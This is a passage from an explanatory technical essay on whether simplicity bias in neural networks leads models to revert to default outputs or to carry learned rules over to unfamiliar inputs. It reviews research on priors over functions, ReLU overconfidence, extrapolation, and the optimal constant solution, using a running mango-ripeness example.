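# Does simplicity bias pull models toward familiar behavior or away from it off-distribution?

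## What simplicity bias is, and what a model can do with an unfamiliar input

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural-network training to find simple functions among the many that fit the training data. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets using examples. A large network can usually fit its examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which would give useless answers on new inputs. Yet trained networks often answer new inputs well, and many researchers credit simplicity bias with much of that success. Wilson (2025), in *Position*, describes deep learning as combining a very flexible space of possible solutions with a "soft preference" for the simpler ones that fit the data.

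The bias also matters for what a trained network does with an input unlike anything in its training data. Experimenters have seen networks fall back on a safe default, and have also seen them keep applying a simple learned rule, with full confidence, where it no longer holds.

### Training, features and distribution shift

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of predicting whether a mango on a market stall is good from two numbers: its color, from dark green to dark brown, and its softness, from rock hard to mushy. A learning algorithm receives these numbers for mangoes that someone has already tasted, each labeled "good" or "bad". It returns a function that labels every possible pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the data.

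A neural network learns in small steps, through a procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The training program computes the network's answers on a few examples, measures how wrong they are with a quantity called the loss, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this, often millions of times.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a model can use to predict the answer, such as the color or softness of a mango, or the outline of an ear in a photograph of a cat. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is the fraction of examples on which it matches the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. A feature can be high in one and low in the other. A highly available feature that predicts the answer in training but fails when conditions change is a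 *shortcut*.

Most classifiers output a probability for each possible answer, and a model's *confidence* is the probability it gives its own answer. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answer is right, so nine in ten of the mangoes that a model labels good with 90% confidence should be good. Calibration is measured over a population of inputs, so a model can be well calibrated on mangoes from one market and badly calibrated on mangoes from another.

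The *training distribution* is the source of the training examples, and it includes which properties occurred together. Standard learning theory assumes that new inputs come from the same source. Under *distribution shift*, they come from a different one. An input is off-distribution (or out-of-distribution, OOD) if the training distribution would rarely or never produce it. If every brown mango in the training market was soft, a hard brown mango is off-distribution, even though brown mangoes and hard mangoes were both common there.

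Good training scores do not determine how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that the training objective measures error only on data from the training source, so it leaves performance on other data unspecified. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows the practical result in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, health records and genomics. In each field, the same training procedure could produce models that scored equally well on held-out data from the training source but could behave very differently in deployment.

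### What "simple" has been taken to mean

Researchers agree less on what makes a function simple than on whether networks favor simple functions. Paren reviews the competing definitions and finds no consensus. Some definitions count the straight pieces in the boundary between a function's answers, so a single line is simpler than a zigzag. Others use frequency, so a function is simple if its output changes slowly as its input changes. A third group measures how small a model can be and still learn the function, or how easily a basic linear method can read the feature out of an untrained network. The most abstract definition is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the function. Nobody can compute that length in general, so experimenters use the size of a compressed file instead.

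These measures can disagree, for example on parity rules. One such rule takes a row of twenty switches and outputs "yes" if an odd number of ten particular switches are on. The rule is short to describe. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten switches from twenty, so about 18 bits are enough to specify which ten matter, whereas a full table of answers would need more than a million entries. But the rule is complex by the frequency measure, because flipping any one of the ten switches reverses the answer. Parity rules are also notoriously hard for networks to learn, which is why Paren builds test data out of them.

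Sterkenburg and colleagues raise the deeper difficulty that description length depends on the language used, so a function that is short to describe in one language can be long in another, and vice versa. Counting parameters instead doesn't solve the problem. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one adjustable number, α, yet for any number of points, there is some set of that size for which the family can match every possible assignment of yes/no labels. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) applies the objection to the theory of ideal prediction that often underlies appeals to Occam's razor, since any predictor that someone can actually run depends on a particular, computable choice of description length.

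The choice of simplicity measure usually matters little. Paren expects the measures to correlate strongly except on specially constructed functions, and some experimental evidence supports him. The choice matters more when an argument depends on which of two particular rules is simpler, as arguments about unfamiliar inputs often do.

### The Boolean-function experiments

The cleanest measurements of the bias come from Mingard, Rees and colleagues in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They chose a problem small enough to survey completely. Each input is seven yes/no values, so there are 128 possible inputs. A function gives a yes/no answer for each input, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to express all of them.

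They first measured the *prior*, which is how probable each function is before any training. They drew the network's parameters at random a hundred million times and recorded which function each draw produced. For each function, they also computed a complexity, K, based on how much a standard compression method could shrink its list of answers.

Randomly drawn parameters produced simple functions far more often than complex ones. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity in bits, so each extra bit about halved the probability. If all functions had been equally likely, almost every draw would have produced a patternless list, and no function would have been likely to turn up twice. No training had taken place, so the skew came from the way parameters map onto functions.

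Earlier work had found this kind of skew but had no way to weaken the bias and see whether performance suffered. Mingard and colleagues did this using networks with the tanh activation (the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input), in which widening the spread of the random starting parameters weakens the preference for simple functions. They compared a spread of 1 with a spread of 8, trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, and tested it on the other 64, over a thousand random starts.

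About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training answers perfectly. A learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network did far better than chance, and the network with weakened bias did significantly worse than the strongly biased one. Both did badly on very complex targets. The strongly biased network typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakened one typically learned a more complex one.

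Surprisingly, the simplest functions in the weakened network were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. This was not enough, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has a prior of 2^(−K), the growth and decline cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the prior falls a little more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K), the total at level K is 2^(0.2K), so complexity 100 has 2^10, or about a thousand, times the total probability of complexity 50. In the experiments, SGD could not overcome this advantage of complex functions.

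Mingard and colleagues say the bias helps only because the data people care about has structure that a simple function can capture. Averaged over all possible targets, their strong network, their weak network and the random learner would perform equally badly, as the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory require. On two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), error again rose as they weakened the bias. When they scrambled a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the strong network's advantage shrank.

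Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good prediction. It is therefore a substantive assumption that the bias matches the world, and the phrase "Occam's razor" tends to hide this. The experiment is also limited because its 64 test inputs came from the same pool as its 64 training inputs, so the result concerns new inputs of a familiar kind. A bias that suits the training distribution may or may not suit inputs outside it.

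### The bias depends on the architecture

Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias in tanh networks by widening the spread, but this barely changed it in networks with the more common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied such differences systematically. They filled networks of many designs with random parameters, evaluated each on a regular grid of inputs, and scored the resulting function by its frequencies, by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and by how well it compresses. The three scores tracked one another closely, which is the evidence in Paren's favor.

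Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or parameter size. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as depth and parameter size grew. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, and residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, also pushed networks toward simplicity. Width made no difference. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies and found it practically useless as a learner.

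These tendencies lasted through training. On a modular arithmetic task, where the right answer flips back and forth rapidly as the input changes, ReLU networks reached perfect training accuracy but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations solved the task after Teney and colleagues tuned them toward higher complexity. A similar adjustment changed which feature a network relied on when a band of color and a handwritten digit both predicted the label. Networks with a low preferred complexity used the color, and those with a medium one were the most accurate on the digit.

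Language models share some of this bias. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, random parameters and had it generate a thousand sequences of 100 tokens (the word fragments it processes). The sequences were far more regular than chance would produce, and how regular they were depended on the activation function. Paren trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and plain layered networks on parity rules, and reports a stronger simplicity bias in the Transformers. His Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design.

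The claim that neural networks favor simple functions is therefore about the designs that people have come to use. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later searched automatically for better activation functions. On image tasks, the search found activations nearly identical to the standard ones. On several other tasks, it found activations that favored more complex functions and performed better.

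### Why data cannot settle every case

Suppose that in the training market every soft mango is brown and every hard one is green. Under Rule A, a mango is good if it is soft. Under Rule B, a mango is good if it is soft and brown. The two rules agree on every mango in the market, so tasting more of those mangoes cannot show which rule is right.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, makes this exact. For training data S,

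P(A | S) / P(B | S) = [P(S | A) / P(S | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The left side is the posterior odds, meaning the odds after seeing the data. The first factor on the right compares how well the rules predict the data. If both rules fit every example, that factor is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Suppose rule A has a prior of 2^(−10) and rule B has a prior of 2^(−20), as if B took ten more bits to write down. The odds are then 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favor of A, whether the rules have fit ten mangoes or ten million. More data eliminates other rules, so A and B can both become more probable, but the ratio between them stays the same.

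If labels are always correct, tasting one soft green mango eliminates one of the rules. If one label in ten is wrong, each soft green mango labeled "bad" multiplies the odds in favor of B by nine, so four of them (9^4 = 6,561) are enough to outweigh the 1,024. Ten million uninformative examples cannot do this, so it matters a great deal which properties occurred together in training.

The same reasoning shows which errors training can remove. If a function is wrong on a tenth of the inputs from the training distribution, the chance that it fits 64 random examples is 0.9^64, or about 1 in 850. But no number of examples can rule out a function that is wrong only on inputs the training distribution never produces.

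The figure of 1,024 compares two particular rules, so it doesn't give the odds of the simpler rule against all the alternatives combined. There are many more 20-bit rules than 10-bit rules. If 1,024 different 20-bit rules all fit the data, their combined weight equals rule A's, and they may disagree with one another about every soft green mango. This is the same counting problem as in the Boolean experiments, but limited to functions that fit the data.

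A language model can show the same pattern from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tested GPT-4 on lists of yes/no inputs with labels. One rule copied the first input value, and the other took a majority vote among three values. GPT-4 answered new cases by the copying rule when the examples fitted both rules, and by the majority rule when only that rule could explain them.

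All of this assumes that training behaves roughly like Bayesian updating from the prior of the untrained network. The main support comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment, counted how often SGD arrived at each function, and compared the counts with an estimate of how often random parameters that fit the data would give the same function. The two correlated closely across several architectures and datasets. They described the match as first-order, with smaller differences that depend on training settings.

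Later work found differences between gradient descent and random sampling. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, trained networks to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart from only 16 images. Properly initialized SGD reached 96.3% accuracy on new images, while random networks that fitted the same 16 images averaged about 83%, so in this case gradient descent added a bias of its own. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that gradient descent's lead over random sampling generally narrows with more data. In their basic network on MNIST, the lead fell from 30.2 percentage points at 30 training images to 13.5 at 600, though in a deeper network it rose again between 300 and 600. Each parameter in their networks could take only two values, which made the measurement feasible but makes the results less comparable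 to those of ordinary networks. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved for a simplified class of networks that random sampling generalizes worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

So the exact odds are not very reliable for a real network, but the qualitative point is more reliable. When two rules agree on every training example, the labels give no reason to favor either one, so which rule the network learns depends on its design and the training procedure. The ratio between the odds of the two rules may also change during a real training run, because an optimizer may drift toward one rule or the other as more of the same data arrives.

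### Reversion and carry-over

A model can respond to an unfamiliar input in two ways. In *reversion*, it gives a default output that depends little on the input. In *carry-over*, it keeps applying a rule it learned in training.

In the mango example, imagine that 70% of the training mangoes were good and the network learned the softness rule. It then receives a mango that is brown and rock hard, a combination absent from its training data. Under carry-over, it predicts "bad", perhaps with 99% confidence. Under reversion, it predicts "good" with about 70% confidence, because that was the share of good mangoes in training. The right answer depends on facts about the mango that neither confidence level reflects. Reversion is right if the mango is ripe and has just come out of a freezer, while carry-over is right if it belongs to a variety that turns brown before it ripens.

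Confidence doesn't distinguish reversion from carry-over either. If 99% of the training mangoes had been good, a model that reverted to its default would answer "good" very confidently. A model that applied a learned rule could be unsure about a fruit near the borderline between soft and hard. One confident error on a strange input is therefore weak evidence about what the model is doing. A better test is to vary the strange inputs. Under reversion the output hardly changes, while under carry-over it changes with the feature the rule uses.

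Simplicity favors carry-over when it is measured by description length. The rule "soft mangoes are good" is shorter than "soft mangoes are good within the range seen in training, and otherwise predict 70%", because the second rule has to specify where the familiar range ends. When simplicity is measured by frequency, the answer is less clear, since a curve that levels off outside the data can be as smooth as one that keeps climbing. Some theory for untrained systems points toward reversion, since the simplest function of all gives the same answer to everything. *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) proves for one kind of layered system that increasing depth first pushes outputs toward simple functions and then collapses them onto the constants "true" and "false". But a network that has fitted its training data cannot be constant on that data.

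"Familiar behavior" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the average training output, which for the frozen mango is "good, 70%". It can mean the learned rule, which gives "bad". Or it can mean what the designers wanted, which was to find fruit worth eating, and by that standard the frozen mango is good. A network can follow its learned rule exactly and still not do what its designers wanted. Their goal may never have affected any training label, in which case neither the data nor a preference for simple functions would lead the network to follow it.

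## Why some networks grow more confident far from their training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that classifiers built from ReLU units, a large family of networks, approach 100% confidence far enough from their training data. The proof assumes almost nothing about the training data or how well the network learned from it.

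### A network made of linear pieces

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. While no unit switches, each layer only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds them up, so the whole network computes each class's score with one linear formula. The formulas change when a unit switches, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions, each with its own formulas. The number of regions is finite because a finite number of units has a finite number of on/off patterns.

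Now multiply an input x by a growing number a, which moves it outward along a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. A ray that has left a region therefore can't re-enter it, and since the regions eventually run out, the ray must end in one that it never leaves. From there on, the score of each class k is

f_k(ax) = a·s_k + b_k,

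where s_k and b_k are constants. The class with the largest slope s_k pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows without limit.

Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With two classes, the probability of the leading class depends only on the gap g between the scores, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Suppose that at distance a, the score for "good mango" is 2a + 1 and the score for "bad mango" is a. The gap is then a + 1, so confidence is about 0.88 at a = 1 and above 0.9999 at a = 10, although the training data provides no more evidence about mangoes at that distance.

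The proof requires that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in a region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition unless its output is constant. The result holds for "almost any" input rather than every input, because two classes tie for the steepest slope in a few exceptional directions.

The theorem concerns confidence and doesn't determine which class the network predicts. The last region on a ray may contain no training examples, and the class predicted there may differ from the one predicted near the data. This is carry-over in the sense that the network still applies a linear formula learned in training, but possibly one it never applied to a training example.

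Adjusting the scores afterward doesn't help. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides every score by a constant. Dividing by ten cuts the gap in the mango example to 1.1 at a = 10, for a confidence of 0.75, but at a = 100 the gap is 10.1 and confidence is above 0.9999 again. A rule that makes the classifier abstain when its confidence is low also fails, because confidence still rises as a grows.

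In a radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, each score is a weighted sum of functions that peak at the training examples and fade with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that far from the data, the network's probabilities revert to a nearly even split between the classes, rather than to the classes' shares in the training data.

### Straight lines beyond the training range

The argument about regions shows that a ReLU network eventually becomes linear, but possibly only very far away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how soon this happens in networks that predict a number. They proved that along any direction from the origin, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, with an error inversely proportional to the distance. The proof covers two-layer networks trained on squared error, in an idealized limit where the network is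 infinitely wide and the training steps are infinitesimally small. In that limit, training selects the function with the smallest norm (a measure of size) among those that fit the data, which is a kind of simplicity bias.

The predictions of ordinary networks become nearly linear even closer to the training data than the theorem requires. Xu and colleagues trained networks with two or four layers on more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and settings. For each, they picked 5,000 random directions, collected about 100 predictions along each direction starting at the edge of the training data, and fitted a straight line to them. In more than 96% of cases, the line explained over 99% of the variation.

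A network that continues in a straight line will miss a target that curves. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) work through x² with training inputs between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. The line gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and 171 at x = 30, where the true value is 900.

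Extrapolating in a straight line can give the right answer when the target is itself linear. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealized network converges to a linear target as data accumulates, if the training distribution reaches out in every direction from the origin. Coverage in every direction matters because a ReLU network can represent functions that bend. Suppose every training input is positive and the target is y = x. The function y = |x| fits those examples equally well and differs from the target only on negative inputs. Ordinary linear regression wouldn't have this problem because it can't represent a bend.

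Experiments by Xu and colleagues supported this. Networks trained on inputs from all directions extrapolated linear targets well. Errors were much larger when one input was fixed at 0.1 throughout training, or when some inputs were always positive or always negative. Xu and colleagues connect this result to training sets with missing combinations, such as a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. The hard brown mango is also a missing combination.

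The other way to make extrapolation work is to build the nonlinear part of the problem into the network or its inputs. Xu and colleagues tested a network that predicted the motion of stars under gravity, and it did poorly on unfamiliar masses and distances. It extrapolated better when they gave it a precomputed quantity from the law of gravity, which made the remaining calculation nearly linear. Choosing that quantity required knowing the physics, although it added no information about the stars.

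More recent work supports the view that good extrapolation depends on outside knowledge of this kind. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin(x) with a polynomial that closely approximates it between −π and π. The two functions diverge outside that interval, but data from inside it can't reliably distinguish them once the noise is larger than the difference between them. Giving a network sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs puts distant values of x on the same circle as the training data, but this helps only if the true pattern repeats. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives guarantees of stable extrapolation from assumptions about the target function. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) finds that a model's extrapolation is governed by its built-in biases rather than by its fit inside the training range.

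### Images, other activations and transformers

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem on confidence does not directly apply to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded. They tested the idea anyway by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which it always did. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. When they projected the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, about 99% or more still received over 95% confidence.

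That last figure is less alarming than it looks, because the test images for the house-number network were probably almost all white and almost all alike. If the noise is spread evenly over the valid range, multiplying it by 28 pushes about 27 of every 28 pixel values to the maximum. On smoothed noise without the scaling, the digit network's average confidence was 46%, against 99% on real digits, and image classifiers often become less confident on unusual images. Ordinary noise therefore doesn't reliably produce high confidence, although a deliberate search near those smoothed noise images found variants with almost 100% confidence.

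The shape of the error depends on the activation function. When Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with sigmoid units, which flatten in both directions, the network leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. They also tried GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and fades to zero in the other, but 14 of 15 trained GELU networks kept growing on both sides because some of their units grew to the left and others to the right.

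Normalization makes a larger difference. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analyzed infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. Without layer normalization, some training sets make the average prediction grow without limit. With one layer normalization anywhere in the network, the average prediction stays bounded for any training set. They also trained ordinary networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. All the networks did about equally well on small proteins, but on larger ones, those with layer normalization explained about 50% of the variation in the target, compared with 31% for the network without it.

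Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded output can still be wrong, because sometimes the trend does continue. Bounding the class scores would not guarantee modest confidence either, since a score gap of 10 already gives a confidence above 0.9999.

Transformers can fail in a different way. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained transformers to predict a polynomial's value at a new point from examples in the prompt. The training polynomials had coefficients between −1 and 1. For straight-line functions, the mean squared error was 0.000009 in that range, 0.62 when coefficients ran from −3 to 3, and 27 when they ran from −10 to 10. Ordinary least squares stayed exact in all three ranges, so the prompts contained enough information for exact predictions.

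As the inputs grew, the transformers' predictions stopped following the function and settled at a fixed upper or lower limit. This fits neither reversion nor carry-over neatly, because the output hardly changes but sits at an extreme instead of the training average. Naim and colleagues proved that normalization just before the output bounds the prediction. Normalization inside the network isn't enough, because residual connections can carry large values past it. When they trained a transformer without the final normalization, the bound disappeared but the error still grew sharply, so the bound had not been hiding a general method that the network had learned.

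The original theorem still holds for the networks it describes, but it doesn't cover many current models. Language models take tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled toward infinity, and they typically normalize their signals. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of unbounded error to networks that output unrestricted numbers and have no normalization. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites ReLU-type activations as a core reason for overconfidence far from the training data, but it also cites evidence that recent models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated. Both can be true because a calibration score depends on the test inputs.

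### Remedies

One remedy is to train for low confidence on strange inputs. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalized confident answers on them. In a stronger version, they searched around each noise image for the variant that produced the highest confidence and penalized that one. On CIFAR-10, this version cut average confidence on noise from 83% to 10%, the confidence of an even split among ten classes, without increasing the error rate on ordinary photographs.

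The improvement didn't extend to every kind of strange input. The same network's average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes, was still 76%. Scaling up the noise could still produce 99.9% confidence, although the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could remove the problem completely.

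Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, found a smaller change that removes the climb toward 100%. Ordinary training keeps a single value for each parameter. They replace it with a bell curve of plausible values and average the predictions over that curve. For two classes, this roughly replaces the gap g with

g / √(1 + πv/8),

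where v is the variance of the gap. Far from the data, the gap and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so the ratio levels off. In the mango example, suppose the standard deviation of the gap is a. Confidence is then about 0.84 at a = 1 and 0.85 at a = 10, and it approaches 0.83 as a grows.

Treating only the last layer this way is enough. This can be done after training, and with two classes it leaves the boundary between them unchanged. The limit on confidence may still be high, and widening the bell curve to lower that limit also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. The proof covers two classes, and experiments support the method for more.

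Other methods aim to give the model an explicit default for unfamiliar inputs. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) presents a classifier whose class probabilities become nearly equal far from the training data. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to interventions, estimates how common an input's internal representation is. The linear growth that makes an ordinary classifier overconfident pushes strange inputs into regions where this estimate falls to zero, so the model assigns them almost no evidence.

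The original problem matters most when an input can keep growing, as time does. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict the stage of a patient's disease from brain scans, earlier test scores and the date of the forecast. They proved that ordinary ReLU classifiers become overconfident in long-range forecasts. They trained their models on a study's data from 2005 to 2008 and tested them on patients in the same study between 2016 and 2025. A Bayesian last layer substantially improved the long-range predictions, although the later data contained only 103 observations.

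## When strange inputs push a network toward its average answer

Inputs that grow without limit are less common in deployment than blurred photographs, drawings of familiar objects or reviews by new customers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied shifts of this second kind in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* and found that predictions usually moved toward a fixed default as inputs became stranger. The default was close to the best answer a model could give without seeing the input. The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, provides the clearest experimental evidence of this reversion.

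### The optimal constant solution

The *optimal constant solution* (OCS) is the single output with the lowest average training loss if the model ignores its input. For N training answers y_i and a loss L, it is the value c that minimizes

(1/N) × Σ L(c, y_i).

The answer depends on the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is −log q when the model gives probability q to the correct answer. Suppose 70% of the training mangoes are good, and a model gives every mango the same probability q of being good. Its average loss is

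−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The derivative is zero when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so q = 0.7. With more classes, the same calculation gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. For ten equally common classes, the OCS is 10% for each class.

With squared error, the average loss of a constant c is (1/N) × Σ (c − y_i)², which is lowest when c is the average training answer. If the mangoes in the training data cost 1, 2 and 6 dollars, the OCS is 3 dollars.

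Kang and colleagues also trained models to predict the center and width of a bell curve, using the Gaussian negative log-likelihood loss. The OCS is then a curve with the mean and spread of all the training answers, which is usually much wider than the curve for any one familiar input. With this loss and with cross-entropy, reversion usually makes a model less certain. A model trained on squared error doesn't output a measure of uncertainty, so its prediction just moves toward the average.

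### The experiments

Kang and colleagues trained models on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions:

- CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial corruptions
- ImageNet photographs, replaced by sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects
- product pictures of office and household items, replaced by photographs, clip art and paintings
- two image collections, one of living things and one of objects, in which the test classes were the same but the subtypes were new
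- images of skin lesions from patients in other countries
- photographs of faces with added blur
- Amazon reviews by other customers

The classifiers used cross-entropy. The models for skin lesions and faces, which predict numbers, used the Gaussian loss. A third group, which predicted rewards in a task that allowed the model to abstain, used squared error.

To score how far each test set was from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The score was the average probability the classifier gave that a test example came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not distinguish the sets, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. They then measured how far the original model's predictions were from the OCS, using squared distance for the reward models and KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions,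 for the other models.

Predictions moved closer to the OCS as the score rose. This trend was fairly consistent across the three losses, images and text, and natural and artificial shifts.

One alternative explanation is that strange inputs merely produce smaller outputs. Both explanations predict the same result for a classifier with equally common classes, because shrinking all the scores to zero gives an even split, which is also the OCS. They predict different results for the Gaussian models. When Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs of cars, these models predicted a larger spread, as the OCS explanation requires.

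Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score has limits. It measures whether two sets differ, so a test set of only soft mangoes from the training market would score highly, even though the model could handle all of them. Distances from the OCS can also be compared only between test sets with similar mixes of answers.

The evidence is weaker for text than for images. It comes from one dataset and one small transformer, DistilBERT, and the shifted test set contained only reviews the model had misclassified. Kang and colleagues chose those reviews to amplify the shift, but models are often less confident on their errors even when the inputs are familiar. This selection alone could have moved the average prediction toward the OCS.

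### How the signal fades

A layer multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers called its weight matrix, which amplifies some patterns and suppresses others. It also adds constants called biases, which are the same for every input.

Suppose a layer multiplies the first number in its input by 3 and the second by 0.1. It turns a familiar input, (1, 0.1), into (3, 0.01). A strange input, (0.1, 1), is the same size but becomes (0.3, 0.1), about a tenth as large as the output for the familiar input. If later layers also respond weakly, the signal keeps shrinking while the biases stay the same, so the biases determine more and more of the output.

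Kang and colleagues checked each part of this explanation in networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Stranger inputs overlapped less with the directions that the weights amplify. They produced smaller signals in the later layers, and the difference grew with depth. Kang and colleagues also calculated what the networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, leaving only the constants. The result closely matched the OCS for both cross-entropy and squared error.

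In the mango example, a bias of 0.85 toward "good" gives a probability of 70%, the share of good mangoes in training, when there is no other signal. Suppose a familiar soft mango adds 4 to that 0.85 and a familiar hard one subtracts 4. The probabilities of "good" are then 99% and 4%. If strange mangoes produce a tenth of the signal, the probabilities are 78% and 61%, both much closer to 70%.

ImageNet networks showed the same trends, and so did smaller networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or no normalization. The consistency across normalization types is somewhat surprising because normalization rescales signals inside the network.

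One possible reason the constants encode the average answer is that networks learn it first. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks early in training gave nearly the same output to every input, close to the OCS, before they began to tell inputs apart. They proved that this happens in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, if the networks have biases. A bias acts like an input that equals 1 for every example, so all the examples contribute to learning it, and it grows quickly.

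Rubruck and colleagues saw the same phase in convolutional image networks and a similar early pattern in people who learned a category task over three days. They connect this phase to networks' tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones, since a constant is about the simplest possible function. Networks that learn the OCS early may not still encode it in their biases when training ends, but measurements by Kang and colleagues suggest that they often do.

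### Low-rank weights as a form of simplicity

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent input directions that affect its output. The output of a rank-one matrix depends on its input along only one direction. Kang and colleagues argue that training pushes weight matrices toward low rank, which leaves many directions in which a strange input can produce almost no signal.

Their main theorem covers deep ReLU networks without biases that classify inputs of length at most 1 as −1 or +1. It assumes that training minimizes the exponential loss, exp(−y·f(x)), in infinitesimally small steps and eventually fits every example. Earlier theory had shown that the weights of such networks move toward a solution to the problem of minimizing the sum of the squared weights while keeping y·f(x) at 1 or more for every training example.

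This rule penalizes directions that don't help fit the examples. A layer that multiplies one useful direction by 3 adds 9 to the sum. If it also multiplies a useless direction by 3, it adds 18 in total and fits the examples no better. The best solution in deep and wide networks therefore has weight matrices close to rank one.

This is a bias toward simplicity as measured by description length. A thousand-by-thousand matrix normally takes a million numbers to write down, while a rank-one matrix of that size takes about two thousand. The resulting function also depends on fewer properties of its input.

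According to the theorem, the final output will be small if a strange input has little overlap with the preferred direction at any layer. Kang and colleagues hypothesize, but don't prove, that strange inputs do have little overlap, on the grounds that training never adjusted the weights for such inputs.

The proof has other gaps. It assumes that training finds the best possible solution, whereas the earlier theory guarantees only a point that meets the first-order conditions for one. The stated limit on the output is also loose. It is proportional to

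ε + C^(−1/L) × √((L + 1)/L),

where ε is the overlap, L is the number of layers and C is a constant. As L grows, the second term approaches 1, so the limit never becomes small. A tighter expression earlier in the proof does shrink to zero with depth. The theorem therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

A network without biases also cannot store how often each label appears in the training data, so the labels tie when its output shrinks to zero. Kang and colleagues address this by adding one bias at the end of the network. They prove that its final value is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples that the network fits by the narrowest margin. If seven of ten such examples are labeled +1 and three are labeled −1, the sum is 4 and the bias favors +1. The bias approximates the OCS if these examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training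 set, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

### When the default is to abstain

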